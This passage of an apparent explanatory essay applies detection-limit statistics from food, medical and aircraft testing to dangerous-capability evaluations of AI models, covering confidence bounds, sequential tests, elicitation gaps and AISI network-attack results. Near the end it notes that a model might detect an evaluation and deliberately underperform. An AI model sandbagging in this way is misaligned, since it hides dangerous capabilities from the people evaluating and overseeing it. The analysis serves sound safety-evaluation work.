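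These numbers of tests are enough to put an upper limit on the rate, but estimating the rate takes more. Eurachem/CITAC's rule of thumb is five to ten times as many, even for a rough estimate. According to the report on a 2022 Eurachem workshop, Ricardo Bettencourt da Silva, one of the guide's editors, put the minimum for reliably quantifying a 1% false-positive rate at 1,500 tests on negative cases, about five times 299. The same arithmetic applies to false negatives. Even with 1,500 tests and 15 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.6%.

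A worked example in the guide has 5 misses among 233 positive cases, a false-negative rate of 2.1%. Because the one-sided upper bound is about 4.5%, a laboratory could use this study to claim a rate below 5% but not below 3%.

The choice of formula matters when samples are few. The guide uses the Wilson score formula for its intervals because the formula is simple and can handle small numbers. With no misses, the one-sided version gives an upper bound of about 2.7/(n + 2.7). For 59 samples this is 4.4%, compared with 5.0% from the exact calculation above. For five samples it is 35%, compared with 45%. The exact bound is safer for an assessor because the Wilson formula understates the possible miss rate when a test has no misses, which is the result a laboratory most wants to report.

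Laboratories can do some of this testing after they begin work. For a cheap, heavily used test, such as drug screening, the guide lets the laboratory start by showing that the error rate is below about 5%, then refine the estimate as results accumulate. For an expensive or rarely used test, it recommends running a confirmatory test alongside every sample and recalculating the error rates from time to time. It also recommends inserting blanks and known positives among routine samples.

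If neither data nor a model is available, an analyst can rely on professional experience, though the guide recommends objective evidence wherever possible. It says every laboratory should at least check the more critical of the two error rates, which is the false-negative rate when the claim is that something dangerous is absent.

### Replacing experiments with a model of the signal

When a test depends on an instrument's reading, as in Currie's work on detection limits, a laboratory that knows how the readings vary can calculate how often they will fall on the wrong side of the limit. It may then need only a few dozen measurements to estimate that rate, instead of thousands of tests.

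The guide illustrates this with deltamethrin, an insecticide, in olive oil. A gas chromatograph separates substances by how long they take to pass through a long, thin column. Deltamethrin takes 36.055 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.022 minutes. The laboratory accepts a peak as deltamethrin if it arrives within 0.045 minutes of that time, which should capture 95% of genuine deltamethrin peaks. The laboratory can therefore calculate a 5% miss rate for this step from the model, without counting misses.

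This calculation is only as reliable as its estimate of the standard deviation. If retention times vary 50% more in routine work, because the column ages or the oils differ, about 17% of genuine peaks fall outside the window. Eurachem/CITAC warns that assuming a normal distribution can understate the error rates when the real signal doesn't follow one. A few dozen measurements give little information about how often extreme values occur, and extreme values cause most of the errors.

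The guide's next step seems to contain a mistake. It gives a 1.5% chance that another substance, arriving on average 0.05 minutes before deltamethrin, falls inside the acceptance window. But 1.5% is the chance that the other substance arrives at or after deltamethrin's average time. The window opens 0.045 minutes before that time, so the chance of falling inside it is about 41%. A few experiments with the other substance would have revealed the error.

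Statistical models can produce error rates too low for anyone to check directly. Bettencourt da Silva (2024), in *Evaluation of the uncertainty of qualitative analysis*, describes a method for identifying particles of PET, the plastic used in drinks bottles, by how closely their spectrum matches a reference. He sets the cut-off so that 95% of PET particles pass. He estimates the false-positive rate at 5 × 10⁻⁷%, or five in a billion, from the distribution of match values for other particles. To show a rate that low by testing, a laboratory would have to test about 600 million particles of other materials without an error.

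Searching a database of spectra is a partial check on false positives. In one search that the guide describes, 9,995 of about 270,000 stored spectra contained one characteristic fragment of the banned growth hormone diethylstilbestrol. When the analysts required three fragments in narrow proportions, only the hormone matched. The check is partial because a database usually holds one spectrum per substance, while real samples contain some substances far more often than others. Stephen Ellison, the guide's other editor, told the workshop that libraries of infrared spectra consistently gave more chance matches than the simplest theoretical models predicted, so relying on those models would have made the method look better than it was.

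A signal model also leaves out errors that arise outside the signal, such as a technician swapping two vials. The workshop discussed DNA evidence said to be 400 trillion times more likely if the stain came from the suspect than if it came from an unrelated stranger. A questioner noted that human error somewhere in the process must be far more probable than one in 400 trillion.

Chemists can often trust a signal model because they understand the instrument and can test the model at amounts of a substance where errors are common. Taking the same shortcut with an AI model would require a similarly well-tested account of how its abilities produce its scores.

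### Testing for drug residues below the legal limit

The acceptable miss rate depends largely on what happens after a miss. For donated blood, Eurachem/CITAC wants infection tests whose sensitivity (the share of positives they detect, or 1 − β) has a lower confidence limit close to 100%. For microplastics in the environment, it considers 95% adequate because analysts identify many particles before judging how polluted a place is. In doping control, wrongly accusing an athlete is much worse than missing a cheat, so a laboratory may report a negative result whenever it lacks proof.

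The European Union accepts a 5% miss rate when laboratories screen meat, milk and other animal products for veterinary drugs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/808* (2021) contains the current rules. A screening method flags suspicious samples, and a confirmatory method then identifies the substance. Regulators call a miss a "false compliant" result because a sample that meets the rules is "compliant".

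The earlier EU rules (EUR-Lex, 2022) allowed only screening methods with a false-compliant rate below 5% "at the level of interest". This level is the legal maximum residue for an authorised drug or, for a prohibited one, the concentration at which authorities must act, if the law sets one. Methods validated under the earlier rules could keep following some of them until June 10, 2026.

Under the 2021 regulation, the laboratory chooses a screening target concentration at or below the level of interest. The European Union Reference Laboratories' *EURL Guidance Document on Screening Method Validation* (2023) tells laboratories to set the cut-off by measuring blank samples, then the same samples spiked at the target concentration. No more than 5% of samples at the target may fall below the cut-off. For authorised drugs, the guidance recommends a target of half the legal limit, or as low as possible,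 because a lower target makes a miss at the limit less likely.

As an invented example, suppose the legal limit for a drug is 100 micrograms per kilogram, and the readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20% of the true amount. If the laboratory sets its target at the limit, the cut-off is about 67 (100 − 1.645 × 20), and the method misses 5% of samples at the limit. If it sets the target at 50, the cut-off is about 34 (50 − 1.645 × 10). The method then misses 5% of samples at 50, which are legal, but only about 0.045% of samples at the limit, or one in 2,200.

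Testing at half the limit requires far fewer samples. Showing a miss rate of 0.045% directly would take about 6,700 samples at the limit with no misses, whereas 59 samples at half the limit can show a rate of 5% there. The laboratory then assumes that detection improves with concentration as the model predicts. An ingredient that blocks the test at every concentration would break this assumption, so the laboratory still has to test the method on different foods.

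In practice, a laboratory might spike only about 20 samples at the target. If the test misses one, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is 22%. Even if it misses none, the bound is 14%. Either result meets the 5% criterion without showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. The margin between the target and the legal limit makes up for much of this uncertainty. In the invented example, even if the true miss rate were 22% at the target of 50, the method would miss only about 0.2% of samples at the legal limit of 100.

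The lower target also requires more confirmatory tests. Samples containing 50 micrograms per kilogram are legal, but the laboratory sends 95% of them for confirmation when the cut-off is 34 and about 4% when it is 67. Regulators can tolerate these extra positives because the confirmatory test will clear the samples. They are stricter about the final result, and the regulation allows at most a 1% chance of error when a laboratory reports a prohibited substance, compared with 5% for other substances.

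The regulation's definition of β could confuse an assessor. It describes β as the probability that a sample is truly non-compliant "even though a compliant measurement result has been obtained". Read literally, this is the chance that a negative result is wrong. The reference laboratories instead calculate the false-negative rate, which, unlike that probability, a validation study can measure by itself.

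A 2024 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, refers to the same 5% criterion. The Commission noted that one method of calculating detection capability for prohibited substances covered only targets that already met this criterion, and that the rules also needed to cover targets that didn't.

Food with an illegal residue can go on sale if screening misses it. One contaminated carcass is unlikely to cause much harm, because legal limits include a safety margin, and a farm that regularly breaks the rules may face further tests. Three independent tests, each with a 5% miss rate, would all miss a residue about once in 8,000 times. Repeating the test helps much less if the same feature of the samples causes each miss.

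### Medical tests and aircraft inspections

Tests for HIV in donated blood have to meet a much stricter standard, because a miss can infect the recipient. The EU's common specifications for these tests call for at least 400 samples positive for HIV-1, the more widespread type of the virus, and 100 positive for HIV-2. If a test detects all 500, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.75% for HIV-1 and 3% for HIV-2.

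The bound applies to people like those who gave the samples, not to a particular concentration of virus or antibody. In the first days after infection, a person may not yet have enough of either for a test to detect. Manufacturers therefore also test samples taken repeatedly from the same people as their infections developed. Adding hundreds of samples from long-established infections would tighten the bound, but it would not show how often the test misses infections in those first days.

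For rapid COVID-19 antigen tests, the World Health Organization accepted a sensitivity of 80% compared with a laboratory PCR test, so a test could miss up to one infection in five. The figure applies mainly to the first week of symptoms, when people tend to carry the most virus. If a manufacturer tested 100 infected people and missed 20, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 28%. Health authorities could tolerate these misses because the tests were cheap, gave an answer in minutes and could be repeated a day or two later, though someone who wrongly tested negative might still infect others in the meantime.

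Aircraft engineers link the accepted miss rate to the size of the crack. They commonly determine the smallest crack that an inspection method finds at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. To demonstrate this for one crack length, inspectors can examine 29 parts with cracks of that length and find every crack, as in the first row of the table. They can also test cracks of many lengths and fit a probability-of-detection curve. MIL-HDBK-1823A, the US military's handbook on the subject, recommends at least 60 flawed sites for inspections that give only a yes-or-no result.

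Engineers allow for a 10% chance that an inspection will miss a crack in a wing. They assume that a crack of the demonstrated length remains after the inspection, calculate how fast it will grow and schedule the next inspection before it becomes dangerous. If a crack goes through three inspections before that point, and each has an independent 10% chance of missing it, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. The crack becomes easier to find as it grows, which lowers the risk, but it may be behind a bracket where every inspector has trouble seeing it.

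## What would amount, sample and detection limit mean for an AI capability?

An AI evaluator doesn't start out knowing whether a model has the capability being tested. An engineer can cut open an aircraft part and measure a crack that an inspector missed, and a technician who has spiked a sample with *Salmonella* knows that the sample contains it. But two people can agree on every test result for an AI model and still disagree about whether it can break into a computer network, because they mean different things by "can".

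### Having a capability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and keeps this ability in a dark room, even though he gets the vases wrong there. A language model can likewise fail with one prompt and succeed with another, so a failure doesn't show that the capability is absent.

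According to Harding and Sharadin, most researchers assume that a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. This is too generous, because the prompt can supply the answer. A user can tell a model to answer "57" to everything and then ask for 23 + 34, and a virologist could paste a working protocol into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a capability by the targets that a system can reach within stated limits on its work and its input, which can exclude such cases. For a dangerous capability, those limits depend on the person misusing the model, who can put only what they know into a prompt and can buy only the computing they can afford.

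An assessor could therefore define a model as having the capability if it succeeds at task T in at least a fraction p0 of attempts, given the best elicitation available to a named kind of actor. A false negative is then a report of "not detected" for a model that meets this definition.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an alternative definition, under which a model has a capability if any circuit inside it can do the task, even one that is never active. This definition would include abilities that no one can currently bring out, so it is less useful for deciding whether to release a model.

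Developers who sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI must match their elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The glossary of the code itself, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The code uses this description for attacks on organisations, but an evaluator could write an elicitation budget in the same form.

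*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing the dangers of different models, uses a much weaker actor: a person with a general scientific education but no specialist knowledge or laboratory, who can only query the model through a company's interface. A negative result for this actor provides little evidence about a trained team with a laboratory.

The table shows how much these choices matter. Suppose T is taking control of a practice computer network, and the second column lists a hypothetical model's true success rates.

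| Actor | Success rate per attempt | p0 = 1% | p0 = 10% | p0 = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with €100 and a public chatbot | 0.2% | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it |
| Small group with €10,000 and its own agent software | 4% | Has it | Lacks it | Lacks it |
| Ten professionals with €1 million who retrain the model | 30% | Has it | Has it | Lacks it |

A developer could truthfully say that a model lacks the capability by setting p0 at 50% or considering only amateurs. The claim is incomplete without p0 and the actor, just as "not detected" is incomplete without "in 25 g".

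The right value of p0 depends largely on how many times the actor can try. At a 4% success rate, 50 independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. That is alarming if failures have no consequences and the actor can easily recognise a success, but less so if one failure alerts the defenders or each attempt takes months of laboratory work. An actor who can make N attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once when the success rate is about 0.69/N. For 1,000 automated attempts, this is 0.07%.

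Definitions of inability from other research can be too lenient for safety. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper about training models to reason, places a task in a model's "null set" if the model's success rate is below about 2.3%, the approximate upper bound after 128 failures in a row. The paper treats success on such tasks as practically impossible, but someone who made 100 attempts at a 2.3% success rate would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

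### Samples and amounts

With this definition, most of the laboratory terms have a counterpart.

| In the food laboratory | In an AI evaluation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of cocoa | The model | Copies of a model are identical, but batches vary |
| Test portion | n attempts at test tasks | The tasks may only resemble the one that matters |
| Amount of *Salmonella* | Success rate at T with the actor's best elicitation | The rate applies only to that task and actor |
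| Enrichment | Elicitation | Evaluators have no standard recipe |
| Matrix | The rest of the model, including any training to refuse | The evaluator can't easily separate it from the target |
| LOD95 | Success rate at which the procedure reports "detected" for 95% of models | Measuring it requires models with known success rates |

The analogy is weakest for the sample. A 25 g portion contains the same powder as the rest of the batch, but evaluators can't ask a model to help make a real weapon and then check whether the weapon works, so they use substitutes such as exam questions or harmless microbes. Harding and Sharadin call the difference between what a benchmark measures and the capability of interest an "operationalisation gap". Running more attempts at a substitute task does not close this gap.

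Evaluators must also decide how to divide the attempts among tasks. Suppose model A always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, while model B solves every task 5% of the time. Both succeed in 5% of attempts on average. An evaluator who picks one task at random and tries it 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing model B succeed but only a 5% chance of seeing model A succeed. With one attempt at each of 50 randomly chosen tasks, the chance is about 92% for both. The food laboratory has the same problem when bacteria are clumped, and it also learns more from many small portions than from one large one.

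### Three possible horizontal axes

The POD curve for *Salmonella* has the amount of bacteria on its horizontal axis. An evaluator could plot results against task difficulty, elicitation effort or the model's level of capability, but only the last produces a POD curve.

Plotting success against difficulty is already common. METR, for example, derives a model's time horizon from a curve of success against task length. This curve describes the model. If METR's software held every model back by the same amount, all the curves would move towards shorter tasks, and METR couldn't detect the problem from the curves.

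A formula from educational testing makes the difference clear. Item response theory, which Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, discuss as one possible theory of AI capability, relates success to a model's ability θ and a task's difficulty b. In its simplest form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For a model with an ability of 2, the success rate falls from 88% to 50% to 12% as task difficulty rises from 0 to 2 to 4, which is the kind of curve METR plots. If difficulty instead stays at 2 and ability rises from 0 to 2 to 4, the success rate rises from 12% to 50% to 88%. This second curve describes the task. It resembles a POD curve because the amount of the target increases while the test stays the same.

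An evaluator can also keep the model and the tasks fixed and plot success against spending on computing or expert help. A food laboratory might similarly plot positive results against hours of enrichment. If success is still rising at the evaluator's highest spending, and the actor could spend more, a negative result doesn't rule out the capability for that actor.

The amount of computing a model uses is harder to control than enrichment time, because some models choose how much to use on each task. Jo and Wilson suggest modelling this amount as depending on the task, the hardware and the model's tendency to deliberate. An evaluator who allows 10 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) should therefore check whether the model stopped after 100,000.

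A POD curve for an AI evaluation needs many models of known capability, some below the threshold and some above it. Running the evaluation a thousand times on one model would give only one point on the curve. The models at each point would also vary more than food samples do. Twenty portions spiked from one culture are nearly alike, but two models with a 4% success rate may come from different companies and respond differently to the same prompt. The curve would therefore average over the models tested, and a new model may not resemble them.

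Estimates of θ can't serve as the known levels of capability, because they come from test results. Using them would be like counting the *Salmonella* in a spiked sample with the method being validated. A time horizon might work as the known level when validating a cheaper test, but only if the horizon is accurate. METR couldn't obtain a robust one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A model of sensitivity at different levels of danger

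Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what a set of tests would show about an AI system if the tests detected some levels of danger better than others. They assume that evaluators can rank all tests on a single scale of danger, y. In their model, a system always fails tests above its true level, y_t, so there are no false positives. Below that level, the tests detect danger at a rate r(y), called the test sensitivity. They also assume that failing harder tests gives no information about the chance of passing an easier one.

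The evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test gives a positive result. For the estimate to be no higher than some level x, every test between x and y_t has to miss:

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from x to y_t

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes e^(−k(y_t − x)). The estimate is too low by about 1/k on average, except near the bottom of the scale, where the scale's lower limit makes the shortfall smaller. Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but they define bias as the average estimate minus the true level, which makes it negative.

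When a system at level y_t has crossed a danger threshold y*, the chance that tests detect the crossing is 1 − e^(−k(y_t − y*)). This is the probability of detection (POD) formula for bacteria, with the distance above the threshold in place of the number of organisms. The chance is zero for a system exactly at the threshold, 50% for one 0.69/k above it, and 95% for one 3.0/k above it.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold of 5 and two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. In another scenario, the evaluators haven't built good tests for the higher levels, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The table gives the chance of detecting that a system is above the threshold.

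| True level of danger | Sensitivity 2 | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 63% | 22% | 22% |
| 6 | 86% | 39% | 39% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 78% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% | 59% |

In the last column, the tests miss even the most dangerous system on the scale 41% of the time. If the threshold were 8 instead of 5, they would miss it 82% of the time, because only the weak tests would count. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the testing budget between dangers near the current estimate and more severe ones.

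Their estimate is a lower bound, since a positive result shows that a system is at least that dangerous. A rule-out claim needs an upper bound, which they leave to future work, but the same formula gives one if the sensitivity is constant. When the highest positive result is at level 3, the 95% upper bound is 3 + 3.0/k. This is 4.5 for the more sensitive tests, which is low enough to rule out the threshold of 5, and 9 for the less sensitive tests, which is too high.

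I would not rely on these figures for a real evaluation. Bova and colleagues themselves say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

They found it hard to work out r(y) from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and want separate experiments to calibrate the tests. The independence assumption is especially doubtful. If an evaluator runs every test with the same poor software, a system may fail them all for the same reason, and adding more such tests will not help.

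### Two ways to miss a capability

An evaluation can miss a capability because its procedure fails to elicit it, or elicits it so rarely that none of the n attempts succeeds. Similarly, a food laboratory can miss contamination because its method fails to detect bacteria in the portion tested, or because that portion happens to contain none.

Suppose a model succeeds at a rate p with the actor's best elicitation, and the evaluator's procedure achieves a fraction a of that rate. The chance that all n attempts fail is:

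(1 − ap)^n ≈ e^(−anp)

This matches the formula for failing to detect bacteria, e^(−ad), except that np, the expected number of successes at full elicitation, replaces d, the average number of organisms.

If p is 10% and elicitation is as good as the actor's, 50 attempts will all fail only 0.5% of the time. If the procedure achieves a success rate of only 1%, they will all fail 61% of the time. Increasing the attempts to 500 reduces this to 0.7%. But if the procedure doesn't bring the capability out at all, running 500 attempts instead of 50 won't help.

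Scoring errors also reduce a. *From Grind to Grasp* calls a test "complete" if it passes every output that meets the goal. A grader who rejects half of a model's correct answers halves the measured success rate, however good the prompts are.

The comparison with bacteria is limited because the POD formula assumes that the method has a separate chance of finding each organism, whereas a bad prompt or a missing tool affects every attempt in an evaluation. Jo and Wilson describe a score as the sum of the model's true performance, systematic shifts caused by the wording, settings and context, and random error. Repeating the same test averages out only the random error.

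Suppose a procedure works fully on 80% of capable models and fails completely on the other 20%. If p is 10%, the false-negative rate after 50 attempts is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^50, or about 20.4%. After 500 attempts it is still 20%. The procedure can't detect more than 80% of capable models, so it has no LOD95, like the food test that an ingredient blocked in 10% of portions.

An unlucky sample also counts as a false negative in AI evaluation but not in food testing. If a food portion contains no bacteria, "not detected" is the correct result even when the rest of the batch is contaminated. An evaluator who says that a model lacks a capability is making a claim that goes beyond the attempts tested, so the claim is a false negative if the model has the capability but happened to fail every time. Reporting only "no successes in 50 attempts" would avoid this error, but readers would have to judge what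 the failures imply.

Chance affects test results most when the behaviour is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers 520 test prompts that produce no harmful response. This result is 77% as likely at a true harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely helps to distinguish between the two rates.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Food laboratories can check a new method against a trusted culture technique, but AI evaluators have no reference method. The nearest substitute is a second team with more time, better tools or more skill. If that team gets the model to succeed, the original negative was wrong. If it also fails, both teams may have missed the capability, so the comparison can show that one procedure is less sensitive than the other, but not how much both miss.

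There is also no agreed procedure that could become the reference. The UK's AI Security Institute says that researchers still need to establish shared elicitation practices, with common tools and norms. Jin and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks use different models, protocols and scales, so a regulator can't combine their results.

Capabilities also lack a common unit of amount. A success rate works as a unit for one task and one actor, but nobody can say whether 4% success at breaking into a network is more or less capability than 10% success at designing a toxin. Jin and colleagues measure a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to manipulation and the harmfulness of its answers, but don't add the three together because the units don't match. Jo and Wilson point out that even on a single set of questions, two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates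 under item response theory, depending on which questions they got wrong.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to solve this problem by rating what each task demands and placing models on the same general scales. It argues that a score can't count as a capability unless the evaluation takes those demands or the task's difficulty into account.

Without a unit of capability, AI evaluators can't use one of the laboratory's most useful shortcuts. A laboratory testing for drug residues can show that it misses 5% of samples at half the legal limit and infer that it misses far fewer at the limit itself. An AI evaluator can give a model an easier version of a dangerous task, but doesn't know whether the easier version requires half as much capability or nine-tenths as much.

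Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Heat or cold can injure *Salmonella* and make it harder to detect, but the bacteria don't change their behavior because someone is testing for them. The EU code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

In the laboratory methods described so far, a larger amount of the target is easier to detect. Bova and colleagues warn that tests could become less sensitive at higher levels of danger if AI systems have an incentive to underperform. The POD curve might then rise at first and fall later, and a procedure that detected the capability in 95% of moderately capable models could miss it in the most capable ones.

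## What can be concluded when a model fails every attempt?

A model can have a capability and still fail every attempt through bad luck. This is the easiest source of false negatives to deal with, because the evaluator can calculate its effect and reduce it by making more attempts. The calculation assumes that the evaluator's elicitation matches the actor's. If the evaluator's elicitation is worse, a negative result is weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

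### Testing whether the success rate is below a threshold

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, treat a negative capability claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The test starts from the assumption that the model has the capability, meaning that its success rate p is at least the threshold p0. The evaluator makes n independent attempts, counts k successes, and calculates how often a model with a success rate of exactly p0 would do that badly or worse:

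P(k or fewer successes) = Σ C(n, i) p0^i (1 − p0)^(n − i), adding up from i = 0 to k

If this probability (the p-value) is 5% or less, the evaluator concludes that p is below p0. With no successes in n attempts, the p-value is (1 − p0)^n, the same expression that bounds a laboratory's miss rate after a study with no misses. The evaluator needs 59 failures in a row to conclude that p is below 5%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%.

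This test starts from the assumption that the model is dangerous. A small study does not reject that assumption, so a developer gains nothing by making too few attempts. Most experiments instead start from the assumption that there is no effect, which a small study tends not to reject.

The test wrongly clears a model at the threshold at most 5% of the time. Its power is the chance that it clears a model below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 1% success rate and the evaluator requires 299 failures in a row. The test has a 74% chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is 0.1%, but only a 22% chance if the rate is 0.5%. If a model is only slightly below the threshold, its developer will need a much larger test to show that it is below.

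Some tests include too few attempts for any result to support the claim that a model lacks a capability. A model that succeeds 10% of the time fails ten attempts in a row 35% of the time, so even ten straight failures can't show that the success rate is below 10%. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A developer that didn't state a threshold could dispute the one inferred from its claim.

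### Ten attempts at a network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack by a model. Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had each failed all 10 of theirs.

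A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table adds one-sided 95% confidence limits.

| Model | Complete attacks | Success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
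| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 30% to 85% |

The ranges for 0 of 10 and 3 of 10 overlap. If Opus 4.6 and the earlier Mythos Preview had the same success rate, and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's by chance about 11% of the time. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which is better evidence that it was stronger.

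The step counts also help explain how complete failure can turn into frequent success so quickly. If a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each of the 32 steps, it completes the attack 3% of the time. At 95% per step this rises to 19%, and at 98% to 52%. Real steps are unlikely to be independent, because a model can get stuck at the same place every time. Even so, counting only complete attacks hides a lot of progress.

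AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The earlier version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish it. AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was weak against industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer who had ruled out the capability based on the earlier version would have needed to test again, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

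Evaluators make few attempts at tasks like these because each attempt is long. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses *The Last Ones* data, which have five runs per model and budgets of up to 100 million tokens per run. If all five runs fail, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 45%. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 runs, or up to 5.9 billion tokens, and lowering it to 1% would take up to about 30 billion. Evaluators can't avoid the extra runs by treating one run as typical, because *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests models on a different set of simulated networks, reports that their results were unstable across repeated runs.

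### Stopping early

When attempts are this expensive, an evaluator will want to check the results as they come in and stop once they are clear. This breaks an ordinary test's guarantee, just as adding samples after a miss does in a laboratory. An evaluator who plans 59 attempts, then extends the test to 93 after one success and to 124 after another, would clear a model with a success rate of exactly 5% about 9% of the time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who checks the p-value after every observation, with no limit on the number of observations, is certain to get a significant result eventually.

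Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose using the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The evaluator chooses a second success rate, p1, that is low enough to be acceptable. After every attempt, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far under p1 by their probability under p0. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), and each success multiplies it by p1/p0.

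With p0 at 5% and p1 at 1%, each failure multiplies the ratio by about 1.04 and each success divides it by 5. The evaluator reports that the capability is below the threshold if the ratio reaches 20, and gives up if it falls to about 0.1. If the model never succeeds, the ratio reaches 20 after 73 attempts. With one success along the way, it takes 113 attempts. The evaluator gives up if the model succeeds twice in the first 25 attempts.

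The limit of 20 works no matter how often the evaluator checks the ratio. The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets that the model is below the threshold. If the model is at the threshold, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, so the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most one in 20. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), this betting approach is equivalent to Wald's test when the evaluator sets no lower limit for giving up.

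Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their procedure needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is truly absent. In the example, a fixed plan that allows up to two successes in 124 attempts clears a model with a 1% success rate 87% of the time. The sequential test clears that model about as often, but it needs only 73 attempts to clear a model that never succeeds, 41% fewer than the fixed plan.

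However, no method can clear a model after fewer than 59 failures in a row at this threshold, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail 58 times in a row more than 5% of the time. Sequential testing therefore needs fewer attempts than a plan that tolerates some successes, but no fewer than a plan of 59 attempts that tolerates none.

Zhou and colleagues go further and let the tester choose each new case in light of earlier results, as a skilled evaluator would. The tester looks for weaknesses, which they define as sufficiently common groups of inputs on which a system performs below a set standard. For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent is a group of tasks on which a model succeeds too often. If the tester finds no such group, the result counts against the claim that this tester's strategy would eventually find one. For the result to support the broader claim that no such group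 exists, the strategy must be one that would find a group if there were one. Zhou and colleagues warn against drawing the broader conclusion when the tester is weak.

The procedures sometimes reached a conclusion with only 20 observations. That is too few for most claims that rule out a capability, because 20 failures in a row still leave a one-sided 95% upper bound of 14% on the model's success rate.

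### Testing for several capabilities

A developer usually tests a model for several dangerous capabilities at once. Suppose there are ten, the model is exactly at the threshold for all of them, and the results are independent. With a 5% error rate for each test, the developer has a 40% chance of wrongly reporting at least one capability as absent.

The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, so each of the ten has to meet a 0.5% standard. This raises the required number of failures in a row from 59 to 104 for a threshold of 5%, and from 299 to 528 for a threshold of 1%. A standard ten times as strict therefore takes less than twice as many attempts.

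The Simes correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. In its original form, it shows only that at least one of the ten capabilities is absent. The statistician Yosef Hochberg extended it to individual capabilities. His version lets the developer report all ten as absent if every p-value is 5% or less, provided that the results are independent or tend to rise and fall together.

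Whether a developer needs to correct for running several tests depends on the claim. If the developer claims that the model has none of the ten capabilities only when all ten tests are negative, a 5% false-negative rate on each test is enough. A model with one or more of the capabilities would have to test negative for every one it has, which happens at most 5% of the time. The developer does need a correction to report ten separate findings, some positive and some negative, with 95% confidence that none of the negative ones is wrong.

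Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend lenient corrections because strict ones such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. They study uplift, the increase in what people can do with a model compared with conventional tools. Their tests assume no uplift until the data show otherwise, so greater strictness makes danger harder to report. The apparent disagreement with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi arises because their test starts from a different assumption, under which greater strictness makes safety harder to report.

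### 520 prompts without a harmful output

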